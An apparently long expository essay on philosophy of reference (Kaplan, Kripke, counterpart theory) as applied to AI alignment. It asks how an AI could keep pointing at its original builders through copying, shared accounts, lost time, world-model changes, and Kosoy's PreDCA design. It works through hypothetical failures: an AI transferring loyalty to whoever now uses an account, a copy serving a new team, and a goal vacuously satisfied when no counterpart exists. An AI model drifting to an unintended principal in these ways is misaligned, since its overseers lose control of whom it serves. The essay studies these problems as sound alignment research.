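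Both the objection and the reply apply to a machine that spreads its belief over many hypotheses. If "actual" in its goal is a label for one particular world, @, the machine has to work out who built it in @ without knowing which of its hypotheses describes @. If "actual" means "this world, whichever it is", the machine can look for its builders within each hypothesis. The answer may then be Chen under one hypothesis and Erin under another because, as Pettit (2004) notes, such descriptions have different referents depending on which world "actually" is read relative to.

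With the dthat version, the machine doesn't have to identify a world, but the content doesn't tell it how to find anybody either. This makes Frege's puzzle a practical problem. Suppose the machine has one entry for the owner of Ben's account and another for the man who reviews code on Fridays, and both are Ben. The two entries have the same content, but until the machine discovers that they do, it may serve Ben under one and ignore him under the other.

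### Storing the rule

On Kaplan's theory, an expression has two kinds of meaning. Its character is a rule that gives a referent in each context, and its content is what the rule gives in one particular context. Two people who say "I am bored" use the same character with different contents. Two expressions can also present the same content in different ways, which Kaplan uses to explain how somebody who points at Venus in the evening and again in the morning can learn something from "that is that". He suggests that two names for the same thing don't differ in character, so the explanation doesn't extend to "Hesperus" and "Phosphorus".

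If a machine stores "the people who built this system" as a rule for finding the referent, it stores a character. The machine can use the rule to identify the builders, but it may also apply the rule again in a new context. If the context moves to t1, dthat[the builders] refers to Ana, Ben, Chen and Erin in every column of the table. Kaplan's operator keeps the reference fixed when the circumstance under discussion changes, but not when the phrase is used again in a new context.

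Copying a system creates new contexts too. Kaplan imagines identical twins, Castor and Pollux, who are raised under exactly the same conditions, with their brains adjusted if necessary to keep them in the same state. Each sincerely says, "My brother was born before I was", and only one of them is right. Soames (2023) concludes in *Ambitious Two-Dimensionalism* that no purely qualitative description in the twins' heads could determine whom each refers to by "I", since they share all such descriptions.

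With software, the twins can actually exist. Suppose Erin copies the system at t1 and assembles a new product around the copy. At first the two sets of weights are identical, and both include the instruction to serve "the people who built me". In the original, "me" refers to the system that Ana, Ben and Chen built, but in the copy it arguably refers to Erin's product.

A system that learns its values by watching people could learn an indexical rule that nobody wrote. The Effective Altruism Forum post about Jamal's marriage plans warns that an AI with the *de dicto* reading of human concern for humans would care about whatever meets the same criterion, possibly including itself. The post adds a third reading, *de se*, which concerns people's attitudes towards themselves as themselves. On this reading, humans care about "creatures like me", and an AI that copied that value word for word would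 care about AIs.

According to the post, the *de se* reading is the most likely one because evolution would have given humans a concern for their own kind. That argument is about what human values are like, and it doesn't establish which reading a given training process would produce. But the mechanism is the same as in Kaplan's twins. If Ana's value is "protect my team" and the system copies the character, the system will protect its own team, not Ana's.

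### Storing the result

The alternative is to run the rule once, at t0, and keep the answer. Kaplan describes an act of naming that does this, which he calls dubbing. Somebody says, "Let's call the Governor 'Bozo'", and from then on "Bozo" refers to that person, whoever later governs. Applied to the builders, with c* as the context at t0 in the actual world, the rule for the name P is:

For every context c, the content of P in c = the content of dthat[the builders] in c*.

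P has the same content no matter who uses it or when, unlike dthat[the builders]. Kaplan warns that adding the equation "P = dthat[the builders]" to the language as an axiom doesn't keep P's content constant, because the right-hand side can have a different content in each context. A programmer could easily make that mistake by storing the name as a shortcut to a query, which the system reruns whenever it needs the name.

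But the content of "Ben" is a man, and a machine can store only a representation of him, such as a name, a photograph or a cryptographic key. Any design that relies on such data needs a rule to connect it to Ben. A rule based on appearance can leave open who is meant. Kaplan analyses a typical act of pointing as presenting "the individual that has appearance A from here now", and observes that the same appearance in a different place may present somebody else, such as a twin. He adds that he didn't look ten years ago as he does in the mirror today, and suspects that nobody else did either. If the system compares a photograph from t0 with the people it sees at t1, the best match may be Ben's younger brother.

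It helps to store the description as well, as long as the system treats it as evidence of who the name refers to and doesn't run it again as a rule. In his "Afterthoughts", Kaplan likens the description in a dthat phrase to a whispered aside, which directs attention to what the speaker is talking about without being part of what the speaker says. A listener who was there can forget the aside, but a machine that has to find Ben years later needs the description and the date in writing.

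The evidence must also connect the file to something outside it. Soames describes someone who knows only that Cicero was the orator who denounced Catiline, and that Catiline was the senator whom Cicero denounced. These descriptions single out neither man, because each depends on the other. Likewise, a record that identifies Ben only as the owner of account 17, and account 17 only as Ben's, singles out neither the person nor the account.

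### Names that change hands

Human names work without much of this, because people pass them on. On Kripke's account, a speaker who picks up a name intends to use it for whatever earlier speakers used it for, and this chain leads back to the person or thing first given the name. Instructing a machine to "serve whoever the previous version's name BEN referred to" is useful only if the designers have made such a link in some other way. Soames's criticism of a similar theory of names applies here. A description such as "the referent of the uses from which mine derives" is true of the right person only because something else has already determined the reference, so the description can't be what determines it.

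Chains can also lead to the wrong referent. Soames tells the story of newcomers who learned the name "Madagascar" from local people and intended to keep its reference. The name had referred to part of the African mainland, but the newcomers assumed that it meant the big island off the coast, and eventually it did, though nobody had decided to change it. New administrators who find "Ben" in the logs and assume that he is the person now using the account could transfer the name to Erin in the same way.

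A single mistaken identification can start the change. In Kripke's example, two people see Smith in the distance and take him for Jones, and one says, "Jones is raking leaves." Soames thinks "Jones" can plausibly refer to both men, because the speaker means to talk about Jones and also about the man she can see. If she then sends her friend to warn "him" about a tornado, Smith becomes the more important referent, and depending on what happens next, he might become the permanent one. Similarly, if Dara sends a message from Ben's account and a system that reads it records "Ben wants the report by Friday," the system has begun to use Ben's name partly for Dara.

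Philosophers disagree about whether today's language models belong to such chains. Steffen Koch argues that a model inherits the reference of names from the people who wrote its training texts. *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* replies that training uses those texts only as data about which words follow which, much as someone might count how often "and" occurs in philosophy books without caring what the books mean. It still concludes that a model's statements can be true or false, because the model's designers intended it to produce true answers and largely succeeded.

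The essay supports its account of training partly with ChatGPT's own explanations of how it works, which are weak evidence. It also grants that the trained program has in effect acquired a semantics, so the method of training may not determine what the model's names refer to. Still, if the essay is right that a model treats names more or less as detailed descriptions, writing "Ben" in the instructions would not be enough. Erin would fit a good part of the description if she had Ben's account, his desk and his duties. And if designers' intentions supply the reference, a second team of designers will have its own intentions.

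### Losing track of time

Kaplan asks what it takes to keep a belief such as "it is a nice day today" once the day has passed, and calls this the problem of cognitive dynamics. Repeating the same words isn't enough, because they are now about a different day. Believing the same content in some unrelated way doesn't seem to be enough either. The natural answer is to replace "today" with "yesterday", but then Rip van Winkle, who sleeps for twenty years and thinks it was one night, can't keep his beliefs about the day he fell asleep. Kaplan finds that strange and leaves the problem open.

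A system restored from a backup is in Rip van Winkle's position. Suppose it stored "the people who have built me by today" at t0, and its updating rule changes "today" to "yesterday" after one night. If it has really been offline for a year, the updated phrase refers to everyone who had built it by the day before it restarted. That group includes Erin, so the system has acquired a new principal by correctly following a sensible rule.

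An explicit date prevents this particular error, since the phrase never needs updating and its reference stays the same even when the system is wrong about the date. But the system must still work out who had done what by then, and if it has lost track of time, it may place Erin's work before that date. Kaplan gives a milder example. Having lost track of the date, he might keep hoping to finish by March 26 without hoping to have finished by yesterday, even though March 26 was yesterday.

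### Referring to people without recognising them

Kaplan argues that speakers don't need to know what they are referring to. A kidnapped heiress locked in the boot of a car, with no idea where she is or what time it is, can think, "It is quiet here now," and her thought is about that place and time. If he is right, a machine's goal can be about Ana, Ben and Chen even if the machine doesn't know enough at t0 to identify them.

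In Kaplan's logic, the heiress could be certain that "here" is where she is, but she still can't tell the police where to find her. The machine could be equally certain, when it uses the phrase, that dthat[the builders] are the builders. That sentence is true in every context, so the machine can't learn from it who the builders are.

Kaplan acknowledges that how people act depends on how they represent somebody. He quotes the philosopher John Perry on two people who each think, "A bear is about to attack me." Their thoughts have different contents, yet both curl up and keep still. If instead they both think that the bear is about to attack a particular one of them, that person curls up and the other runs for help. Likewise, a machine can have a goal that is about Ben and still ignore his request, because it doesn't represent the sender as Ben.

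When Ingrid hears somebody approaching through fog, she can think about "that person" without knowing who it is. She lacks what Kaplan calls recognition, which means connecting the individual in front of you with information you already had. Kaplan treats reference as a matter of semantics and recognition as a matter of knowledge, and he does not analyze recognition.

His claim helps an uncertain agent somewhat, because it means the agent has a right answer to look for. Suppose a request to delete some backups arrives from Ben's account, and the system thinks it 70% likely that Ben sent it and 30% likely that Dara, who isn't a builder, did. Carrying out the request is worth 10 if it came from Ben and −40 if it came from Dara, and ignoring it is worth 0. Acting at once has an expected value of 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 40 = −5. If the system first finds out who sent the request, which reduces the value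 by 1, and acts only if it was Ben, the expected value is 0.7 × 10 − 1 = 6. A system with the goal of serving whoever uses the account would have no reason to check.

The calculation assumes that the system already represents Ben and Dara as two people and can tell what would count as evidence for each. The fixed reference gives the system a reason to find out who sent the message, but the 70% has to come from its world model.

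## Finding the same people after the world model changes

After the AI revises its world model, rigidity still keeps out people who came to fit the description after t0, whichever hypothesis the AI adopts. But it doesn't determine which entries in the new model stand for the people the AI used to represent as ANA, BEN and CHEN. That takes a separate matching rule, and the rules researchers have proposed work best when the old and new entries are nearly the same.

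### What rigidity fixes and what learning changes

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Two-Dimensional Semantics* (2010) explains a kind of table that separates the two matters. Each row takes one possible world as the actual one, and each column is a world under discussion. A cell shows what an expression refers to in the column's world, given that the row's world is actual.

Take the phrase "the people who actually wrote the changes that Ben's account signed before t0". Ben wrote all the changes in world w1, Dara wrote them all in w2, and each of them wrote some in w3.

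| | w1 under discussion | w2 under discussion | w3 under discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| w1 is actual | Ben | Ben | Ben |
| w2 is actual | Dara | Dara | Dara |
| w3 is actual | Ben and Dara | Ben and Dara | Ben and Dara |

The phrase is rigid because every entry within a row is the same. If w1 is actual, the phrase refers to Ben even when the AI considers what would have happened if Dara had done the work. Without "actually", every row would read "Ben", "Dara", "Ben and Dara". Erin isn't in any row because she wrote nothing before t0 in any of these worlds.

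When the AI plans, it compares possibilities within one row, so it can't change its principal by arranging for somebody else to fit the phrase. It moves between rows when it learns about the past. If it starts out nearly certain of w1 and then finds logs that fit w3, it will conclude that the phrase refers to Ben and Dara, not just Ben. This is consistent with rigidity, which doesn't require the phrase to refer to the same people in every row.

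Martin Davies and Lloyd Humberstone (1980) used an operator, "fixedly actually", that shows the difference. Write ⟨v, w⟩ for the cell in which v is actual and w is under discussion. Then:

- "Necessarily S" is true if S is true at ⟨v, w⟩ for every w, where v is the world that is in fact actual. This checks one row.
- "Fixedly S" is true at w if S is true at ⟨v, w⟩ for every v. This checks one column.
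- "Fixedly actually S" is true if S is true at ⟨w, w⟩ for every w. This checks the diagonal, where the world under discussion is also the actual one.

The encyclopedia's example is "Obama actually won the 2008 election". Obama did win, so the sentence is true throughout the row for our world, which makes it necessary. But it isn't fixedly actually true, because it is false in the row for a world where McCain won. The philosopher David Chalmers gives the general pattern in *On the Deeply Contingent A Priori*. "The actual F is F" is fixedly actually true, while "The actual F is a", where "a" names somebody, is necessary if true but not fixedly actually true.

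With this phrase, designers can therefore hope to make "the AI serves the actual authors" true on the whole diagonal, but not "the AI serves Ben", because in the second row the AI serves Dara.

A plain name seems to do better because, on Kaplan's account, a table for "Ben" would contain Ben in every cell. But only somebody who already knows who Ben is can fill in that table, and the AI has to work from its hypotheses.

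In Chalmers's way of filling in the table, a sentence S is true in a world taken as actual if the thinker could know "if D, then S" without further evidence, where D is a neutral description of that world. He argues that this makes "Cicero is Tully" false in some rows, even though both names belong to one Roman. Davies and Humberstone disagree with him, because they think such names contain no hidden "actually". Chalmers's version seems more useful for an AI, because a hypothesis in a new world model is much like D. It may describe bodies, keyboards and login sessions without containing the name "Ben", and the AI has to work out from that description which body is Ben's. Fitting and Mendelsohn doubt that any term is rigid across everything a thinker can't rule out, and their doubt applies to this table, since "Ben" can vary from row to row just as the description does.

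Even this version assumes that every cell has an entry. After an ontological crisis, the AI could know exactly which world it is in and still not know what to enter for BEN.

### Four hundred changes

Suppose Ben's account signed 400 changes before t0. The AI believed that one person had made them all, and its goal referred to that person's entry in its world model, BEN. It then discovers that Ben made 300 of them and Dara made 100. Erin uses the account now.

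The fixed date rules out Erin, who did none of this work. It leaves at least three candidates for what BEN stood for:

- Ben, who made most of the changes and whose name is on the account
- Ben and Dara together, because the old entry summarised the work of both
- whoever had authority over the account's changes, who may have been neither of them

The AI now knows who typed what, so more logs wouldn't help it choose. Suppose it gives the candidates probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. It can either carry out Ben's latest request at once or carry out a compromise that Dara also likes. The next table gives each action's value if each candidate is the right one, followed by its expected value.

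| | Ben | The pair | Whoever held authority | Expected value at 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 | Expected value at 0.5, 0.4, 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ben's request | 10 | 4 | 0 | 7.2 | 6.6 |
| The compromise | 7 | 8 | 3 | 6.9 | 7.0 |

Moving a tenth of the probability from Ben to the pair reverses the decision. If the third candidate stays at 0.1, the AI switches to the compromise when Ben's probability falls below about 0.56. It switches only because its estimate of what an entry in a discarded model stood for has changed. The office and the stored reference are the same as before.

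These probabilities can be based on evidence about whom the designers had in mind, such as Dara's contract or a team page from t0 with three names on it. If the designers knew about Dara, they could also have written down whether she counted, but they couldn't have done this for a complication that nobody noticed.

The AI could also use a decision rule that depends less on exact probabilities. Readers suggest two in the discussion under *The Pointer Resolution Problem*, an online essay about AI goals whose meaning becomes unclear as a model learns. One is to choose the action with the highest worst-case score across interpretations. The other is to add up the logarithms of the scores, which heavily penalises an action for doing very badly under any one interpretation. Both favour the compromise, since its worst score is 3 and that of Ben's request is 0. But both give far-fetched interpretations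 a lot of influence. If the AI thought of a fourth candidate for whom the compromise was worth 0, the compromise would lose its advantage, however unlikely that candidate was. The reader who suggested logarithms also doubted that an AI could keep track of all possible interpretations.

### The pointers problem

Alignment researchers call the general difficulty the pointers problem. A latent variable is something that a model uses to explain observations but that is not itself directly observed. BEN is one, because the AI sees messages and infers a sender. Much of what people want also concerns latent variables in their own models, such as whether a friend is happy. The pointers problem is to identify what, if anything, those variables correspond to in a different model or in the world. Sometimes they correspond to nothing. For example, somebody who wants ghosts to be at peace cares about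 a variable that a better model may not contain.

Good behaviour under the old model doesn't show that an AI has solved this problem. Suppose its utility U depends on a latent variable Λ. It chooses actions by their expected value,

E[U(Λ) | observations, action],

and this quantity depends only on the observations and the action. So an AI that cares about BEN will act exactly like an AI that cares about the corresponding function of the account's messages, as long as neither changes its model. The difference appears when the model changes, which is when the designers most need to know about it.

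*The Pointer Resolution Problem* illustrates the task with an eighteenth-century altruist who asks whether animals have souls in order to decide whether to eat meat. A helpful modern listener could explain theories of moral status, or could work out what the altruist wanted to know and answer yes or no. An AI that has to find BEN in a new model has to do something like the second with its own goal.

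The essay warns that a model learns concepts only as precisely as its training requires. If designers attach a goal to such a concept, the AI may behave well until it learns finer distinctions, and then have several ways to extend the goal. BEN was precise enough to predict messages in office hours, but not to settle Dara's status. The essay suggests tying the training to the intended target at every step, so that the model develops the concepts it needs. It acknowledges that designers must then be able to specify the target well. For a fixed principal, this approach is a reason to show the system shared accounts and staff changes before t0.

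### Mapping the new model onto the old one

De Blanc's method for translating a goal uses a function φ to turn each state of the new model O₁ into a state of the old model O₀, or into probabilities for several old states. Once the AI has found φ, which is the hard part, it can score a new state by translating it with φ and applying the old utility function U to the result.

De Blanc considers models with a finite number of hidden states. At each step the agent acts, the model moves to a state, and that state produces an observation. For each action x, a matrix Tˣ gives the probabilities of moving from one state to another. Another matrix, A, gives the probabilities of each observation. The search for φ goes as follows:

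1. Start with a trial φ from new states to old ones, and a second function, φ⁻¹, from old states to new ones. They needn't be exact inverses.
2. Translate a new state into the old model, predict there what an action will do, and translate the result back. Compare it with the new model's own prediction.
3. Make the same comparison in the other direction, using the new model to predict what happens in the old one.
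4. Compare the observations that the two models predict for matching states.
5. Adjust φ and φ⁻¹ to make the total mismatch as small as possible.

Let D(P‖Q) measure how badly the probabilities in Q approximate those in P, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence added up over the columns of the matrices. The quantity to minimise is

Σₓ D(T₁ˣ ‖ φ⁻¹T₀ˣφ) + D(A₁ ‖ A₀φ) + Σₓ D(T₀ˣ ‖ φT₁ˣφ⁻¹) + D(A₀ ‖ A₁φ⁻¹).

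The two terms with A follow de Blanc's verbal explanation. His printed formula has an extra factor in each of them that doesn't fit the sizes of the matrices.

In his example, an agent believes that it is in a corridor of four squares. It can move left or right, and it can see whether it is at the left end, at the right end or somewhere between. Its goal is to stand at the right end. It then learns that the corridor has five squares. De Blanc ran a simple search ten times from random starting values, and the best result was this:

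| New square | Old square that φ assigns |
|---|---|
| 1 (left end) | 1 |
| 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, with a probability of about one half each |
| 4 | 3 |
| 5 (right end) | 4 |

The new right end therefore scores 1 and every other square scores 0, as most people would expect. But this goal is easy to translate, because the agent can see the ends of the corridor directly. If its goal had been to stand in the old square 2, the same φ would have given the new square 2 a score of 1 and the middle square about 0.5, and it is hard to say whether that would be right. De Blanc notes that translating from one model to the other and back nearly recovers the original information. That holds well for the ends, but the middle square maps back to itself with a probability of only 0.276.

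In the example of Ben's account, the old model has a state in which BEN is sending a message. The new model has one state in which Ben is sending and another in which Dara is. If φ translates both into the old state, they get the same score, because U did not distinguish between them. The method would then treat Ben and Dara alike, whatever the designers would have thought of Dara.

A matching rule could also make Erin a principal again. De Blanc requires φ to depend only on the structure of the models, and that structure may not distinguish t0 from any other time. If Erin's messages behave much as the account's messages always did, φ will translate "Erin is sending" into "BEN is sending" too. The AI would therefore still need the fixed date, and would have to apply it separately by first excluding everybody who hadn't worked on the system by t0.

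De Blanc's search also found several local optima, solutions that no small adjustment improves. In a corridor this hardly matters, but if a different random start led an AI to a different solution, it could end up with a different principal. He says the method isn't computationally practical for large models, and he leaves open what to do if the agent's sensors change.

As a useful precaution, he suggests that programmers specify a family of possible models and translate the goal into each one before they turn the agent on. They could then check where BEN ended up in each model and correct any mistakes, though only in models they had thought to include.

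### Concepts that survive translation

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, ask which latent variables are certain to survive a change of model. They consider two reasoners who make the same predictions about two observations, X₁ and X₂, but may explain them with different latent variables. Here, the two reasoners can be the AI before and after its revision. A latent variable Λ is "natural" over X₁ and X₂ if it meets two conditions:

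- Mediation: for anyone who knows Λ, neither observation carries any information about the other. Formally, P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) · P(X₂ | Λ).
- Redundancy: either observation is enough by itself to work out Λ. In the approximate version, H(Λ | X₁) and H(Λ | X₂) are both at most some small ε, where H is the remaining uncertainty in bits.

Their standard example is the temperature of a gas in a closed container. Anyone can estimate it from any reasonably large chunk of the gas. Once they know it, the detailed state of one chunk gives them almost no further information about another chunk some distance away.

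If the old model's Λ is natural and the new model's latent variables satisfy mediation, then Λ is a function of the new variables, so the AI can compute it from them whatever else has changed. This is because any information X₁ and X₂ share must pass through the new variables, and X₁ and X₂ share Λ, since each reveals it. Wentworth and Lorell also prove the converse, that only natural latents have this guarantee. A new model could use just X₁ or just X₂ as its latent variable, so a variable that can always be computed from the new ones must be recoverable from X₁ alone and from X₂ alone.

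Whether a person meets the conditions depends on what the AI observes and how much it includes in the variable Λ. Let X₁ and X₂ be two months of Ben's conversation. Redundancy seems plausible, since a colleague could tell from either month that the speaker was Ben. Mediation is harder to satisfy. Someone who knows that Ben is speaking can still learn about the second month from the first, because he has unfinished projects and remembers old arguments. If Λ includes everything Ben remembers, mediation comes closer to holding, but redundancy fails because no single month of conversation reveals all of it.

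Another of Wentworth and Lorell's examples suggests a partial solution. In some systems, one part stays the same over a long period while another gets thoroughly scrambled. The lasting part is then approximately natural between the beginning and end of the period. Ben's lasting traits might qualify if the AI compares observations that are years apart. But people don't divide neatly into lasting and passing parts, and a twin might share many of Ben's lasting traits.

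The size of the errors matters too. Suppose Ben had used the account three weeks out of four and Dara the fourth. Let Λ be the person who has the account this week, X₁ Monday's messages and X₂ Friday's. Suppose also that mediation holds exactly and that each day's messages leave a 5% chance of naming the wrong person. The redundancy error is then about 0.29 bits. Wentworth and Lorell's bound on the uncertainty remaining after translation is the mediation error plus twice the redundancy error, or about 0.57 bits. This is a weak guarantee, because the uncertainty before reading any messages is only 0.81 bits. If each day's messages leave a 1% chance of error, the bound falls to about 0.16 bits.

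A more basic obstacle is that the guarantee requires both models to make the same predictions about X₁ and X₂. The AI gave up its old model because that model predicted the account's messages badly, so the guarantee doesn't cover those messages. It could still cover other observations, because Wentworth and Lorell don't require the models to agree about everything. The two models might agree, for example, about meetings that Ben attends in person.

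Even where the guarantee holds, it may apply to the wrong variable. Suppose that each of the 400 changes had a three-in-four chance of coming from Ben, independently of the others. Any large batch of changes would then show roughly the same mixture of Ben's work and Dara's, and someone who knew the mixture would learn nothing more about one batch from another. The natural latent over large batches would be the account's pattern of use, much as a die's bias is the natural latent over two long series of rolls. The AI could carry that pattern safely into its new model without carrying over Ben. Wentworth and Lorell point out that agents who want to communicate must still work out which words refer to which latents over which parts of the world. A designer who wants "Ben" to mean a man should therefore attach the name to observations of the man, such as his face and voice, and not to the account's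 output.

A computer-checked proof from 2026 partly relaxes the redundancy condition. It starts from a weaker requirement, that once the AI knows one observation, the other adds almost nothing about Λ. If some latent variable approximately meets both this requirement and mediation, another meets the stricter conditions with a total error at most a constant times as large. The constant was 1,771 in the first proof, and later work reduced it to 96. With that constant, an initial error of 0.01 bits guarantees only that the final error is below 0.96 bits, which is more than all the uncertainty about Ben and Dara in the example. Numerical tests suggest that the true constant is close to 2, which would make the result much more useful.

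Sam Eisenstat's theory of condensation extends the approach to models with many latent variables, each tied to the set of observations it helps to explain. This suits the shared account better, because a model can have one variable for the account's general pattern and others for the people who use it. If two models organise their variables perfectly by the theory's standard, each concept in one can be computed from the matching concept in the other, provided a concept includes the broader variables above it. But a perfect arrangement again requires that a single relevant observation is enough to work out each variable, and one short message rarely identifies its author.

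### Counterparts instead of the same person

An AI might not need to find the very same individual. In 1968 David Lewis proposed a theory in which nobody exists in more than one possible world. In this theory, "Ben might have been a doctor" is true if some other world contains a doctor who is Ben's counterpart, meaning that the doctor resembles Ben closely enough and nobody else in that world resembles him more.

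The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that counterparts may be a more plausible way to understand what a thinker can't rule out than what might have been. Someone who thought Hesperus might not be Phosphorus was arguably imagining a world in which a different object appeared in the morning or the evening. Similarly, the AI could look for counterparts of BEN in its new model without claiming any of them is BEN. That seems reasonable, since nobody who exactly matched the old entry ever existed.

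But a reference fixed at t0 also needs the word "actually", which counterpart theory has trouble handling. Michael Fara and Timothy Williamson argue in *Counterparts and actuality* (2005) that modal logic with an "actually" operator cannot be correctly translated into counterpart theory. The blog post *Fara and Williamson against the Counterpart Theory* explains that a correct translation must turn every theorem into a theorem and every non-theorem into a non-theorem, but that this leaves open which version of modal logic should supply the theorems.

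The trouble arises when something has several counterparts or none. Suppose the AI wants to know whether BEN actually reviewed a certain change. It could answer yes if at least one actual counterpart of BEN reviewed it, or only if every one did. Now suppose Ben reviewed the change and Dara didn't.

| | BEN has one counterpart | Ben and Dara are both counterparts | BEN has no counterpart |
|---|---|---|---|
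| "Some counterpart" rule | Either "BEN actually did" or "BEN actually didn't" is true, but not both | Both are true | Neither is true |
| "Every counterpart" rule | Either "BEN actually did" or "BEN actually didn't" is true, but not both | Neither is true | Both are true |

Logic requires the result in the first column. In a goal, the other results would affect what the AI does. If Ben wants to release some software today and Dara wants to hold it back, the AI would have to do both under the "some" rule and would have no instruction under the "every" rule.

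The case where BEN has no counterpart is more worrying. If an automated program turns out to have produced everything the AI attributed to BEN, "every counterpart of BEN wants this" is true of any outcome, because there are no counterparts to disagree. An AI whose goal is to satisfy that condition could count any outcome as a complete success. The designers should make the AI treat a missing counterpart as a failure to find its principal.

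Russell (2012), in *Actuality for Counterpart Theorists*, defends counterpart theory by separating two relations that are easy to confuse: being somebody's counterpart and representing that person in a particular line of thought. Russell argues that the second relation varies, and that an account of words such as "possibly" and "actually" must track how those words change it. An AI could do something similar by recording which person an entry represents before it considers a hypothesis, then using that record when it returns to the actual world. It would not have to judge resemblance again at each step, but it would still have to decide first whether BEN represents Ben or the pair.

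Matching by resemblance can also drift, because each revised entry may be very like the one before it while the latest has little in common with the original. An AI that always matches its new model to the previous one could switch its principal from Ben to Erin in small steps, particularly if she gradually takes over his work. Matching every new model directly to the evidence from t0 is safer. PreDCA's separate search within each hypothesis also avoids this drift.

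### Whether a capable AI would manage by default

Perhaps a sufficiently capable AI will find the same people in its new world model without a special rule. There is good evidence that different minds often arrive at the same concepts. Wentworth and Lorell note that babies learn words from a few examples, so they must have singled out most of the likely meanings before they hear the word. Neural networks seem to contain many concepts that people can recognise, and engineers have successfully merged different networks.

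A reader of *The Pointer Resolution Problem* applies the point to language models, which learned their concepts largely to predict what people will say. The reader thinks that "LLMs handle natural language pointers just fine". The reader also argues that scientific upheavals have become rarer, so human concepts probably fit the world fairly well by now.

This is a strong argument about what an AI can understand. Given the logs and Dara's contract, a current language model could very likely explain that two people had shared the account, and why it isn't obvious whether Dara counts as a builder. But an AI can understand whom its designers meant and still have a goal that attaches to something else, such as the account's pattern of messages. The designers could try to give it the goal of serving "the people our instructions refer to", but that goal also has to keep its meaning when the world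 model changes.

The same reader concedes that a language model's response depends heavily on its prompt, so something in the context may make the response wrong. This is a serious weakness when the question is whom to serve, because Erin can write messages from Ben's account, and those messages will be part of the context.

An AI will probably discover that people share accounts long before it can reason well about its own goals. If it attaches its goal to the account at that stage, its later, better reasoning will start from the wrong principal.

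Perfect agreement about concepts would not settle every case either. Two careful investigators could agree that the account had two users and on who made each of the 400 changes, and still disagree about whether Dara helped to build the system in the sense the designers intended.

### Whether people are easier to track than values

A more promising reply is that the AI has to find people, who are easier to track than values. Ben's body follows a continuous path through space. His employer, bank and friends keep track of him for their own reasons, so the AI can check its answer against theirs. An AI that replaces classical physics with quantum physics will still need something like human beings in its model to predict what happens in an office, whereas a soul, or even happiness, may correspond to nothing definite in a better model.

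This seems right about Ben himself. The crisis over his account was so damaging because the AI had identified him by what the account sent. If the designers had attached his name to observations of the man, the AI could have discovered that other people used his account and still known which of them was Ben. Much of the remedy therefore has to come before t0, when the designers can still introduce the AI to the people it will serve.

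But Dara is as easy to track as Ben, so this doesn't settle whether she belongs among the builders. Once the AI has found Ben, it also has to find out what he wants. His wishes are latent variables too, and a better model of his mind could split them just as the better model of his account split BEN. A single wish in the old model might become a habit, a passing impulse and a considered judgement that conflict with one another, and knowing exactly who Ben is wouldn't tell the AI which of them to follow.

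## A design that detects the makers afresh in every hypothesis

An AI that doesn't store its makers' names has no old entry to match when its world model changes. In 2022 Vanessa Kosoy, who works on mathematical theories of agents, proposed a design for such an AI, called PreDCA, for precursor detection, classification and assistance. The designers give the AI a mathematical definition of a precursor, an agent that could have prevented the AI from existing, and the AI applies this definition separately within each of its hypotheses. It then picks out its users from the precursors it finds, infers what they wanted before it started running, and acts on that.

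De Blanc's agent had to translate its goal from each model into the next. Kosoy's AI instead translates every model into a fixed vocabulary of programs and their outputs. One hypothesis may describe the office in terms of accounts and another in terms of quantum fields. The AI can look for Ben in both, because Kosoy's theory treats a person as the program that his brain runs.

### Which programs a world runs

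A world runs a program if it would have looked different had the program's output been different. Suppose a robot moves left when program P outputs 0 and right when P outputs 1. The robot's path depends on P's output, so that world runs P. Marcus Ogren gives a simpler case in *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (2025). A world doesn't run the calculation 7 × 9 if nobody in it ever works out the answer or lays out 63 objects in a 7 by 9 grid, and nothing else in it depends on the answer.

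The formal version uses four ingredients:

- γ assigns an output to every program the AI considers, and Γ is the set of all such assignments. Most of them are wrong somewhere, because the AI doesn't know all the answers.
- φ is a complete physical history.
- Θ, a hypothesis, is a joint belief about γ and φ.
- α is the set of assignments that a physical history leaves open. A program runs if every assignment in α gives it the same output.

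A procedure called the bridge transform turns Θ into beliefs about α. It allows a belief about γ, α and φ if γ always belongs to α and swapping γ for other members of α never produces something that Θ rules out. So the AI may vary the answers to sums in any way that doesn't contradict what the physical world records about them.

Suppose the AI has no idea whether Ben's program will output "approve" or "reject". Its hypothesis gives a 90% chance of a software release if he approves and a 20% chance if he rejects. Kosoy and Alexander Appel, who developed the theory together, proved that the highest probability the AI can give to the program not running is 1 minus the distance between the two predictions, which here is 1 − (0.9 − 0.2) = 0.3. If the release had the same chance either way, that maximum would be 1, because nothing in the world would depend on Ben.

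The test doesn't work with ordinary probabilities, because more or less every program would count as running. Kosoy's hypotheses therefore contain sets of probability distributions, and the AI judges a plan by its worst expected result across the set. In the AXRP podcast interview *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (2022), she explains that this approach, called infra-Bayesianism, was meant for learners that can't assume the true environment is among their hypotheses.

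### Scoring a program as an agent

Most programs want nothing, so the AI needs a way to tell Ben from a spreadsheet. It asks how well a program G pursues a possible utility function U, compared with a policy drawn at random:

g(G | U) = −log₂ Pr[a random policy does at least as well by U as G does].

It then subtracts K(U), the length in bits of the shortest program that computes U. A high value of g(G | U) − K(U) means that G is good at pursuing something simple. The probability that U is what G wants is proportional to 2^(g(G | U) − K(U)).

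Suppose Ben has ruled on 20 requests, and on 18 of them he approved tested changes and rejected untested ones. There are 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, possible sequences of rulings, and the random draw makes each equally likely. The values of K are invented.

| Possible goal | Sequences at least as good as Ben's | g | K | g − K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approve exactly the tested changes | 211 | 12.3 | 8 | 4.3 |
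| Rule exactly as Ben ruled | 1 | 20 | 25 | −5 |

The first goal is about 620 times as probable as the second, even though Ben broke the rule twice. Without the penalty for complexity, the AI would conclude that Ben wanted to do exactly what he did, including his mistakes.

One reader pointed out a weakness in drawing policies this way. Every new ruling adds a bit to g for "rule exactly as Ben ruled", but K stops growing once that goal contains a full description of Ben's brain. With enough rulings, the copying goal scores highest. Kosoy suggests a random draw that favours simple policies, which seems to solve the problem. A policy that takes n bits to describe then has a probability of roughly 2⁻ⁿ, so g can't be much more than n. The copying goal also takes about n bits to state, so its score stays near zero.

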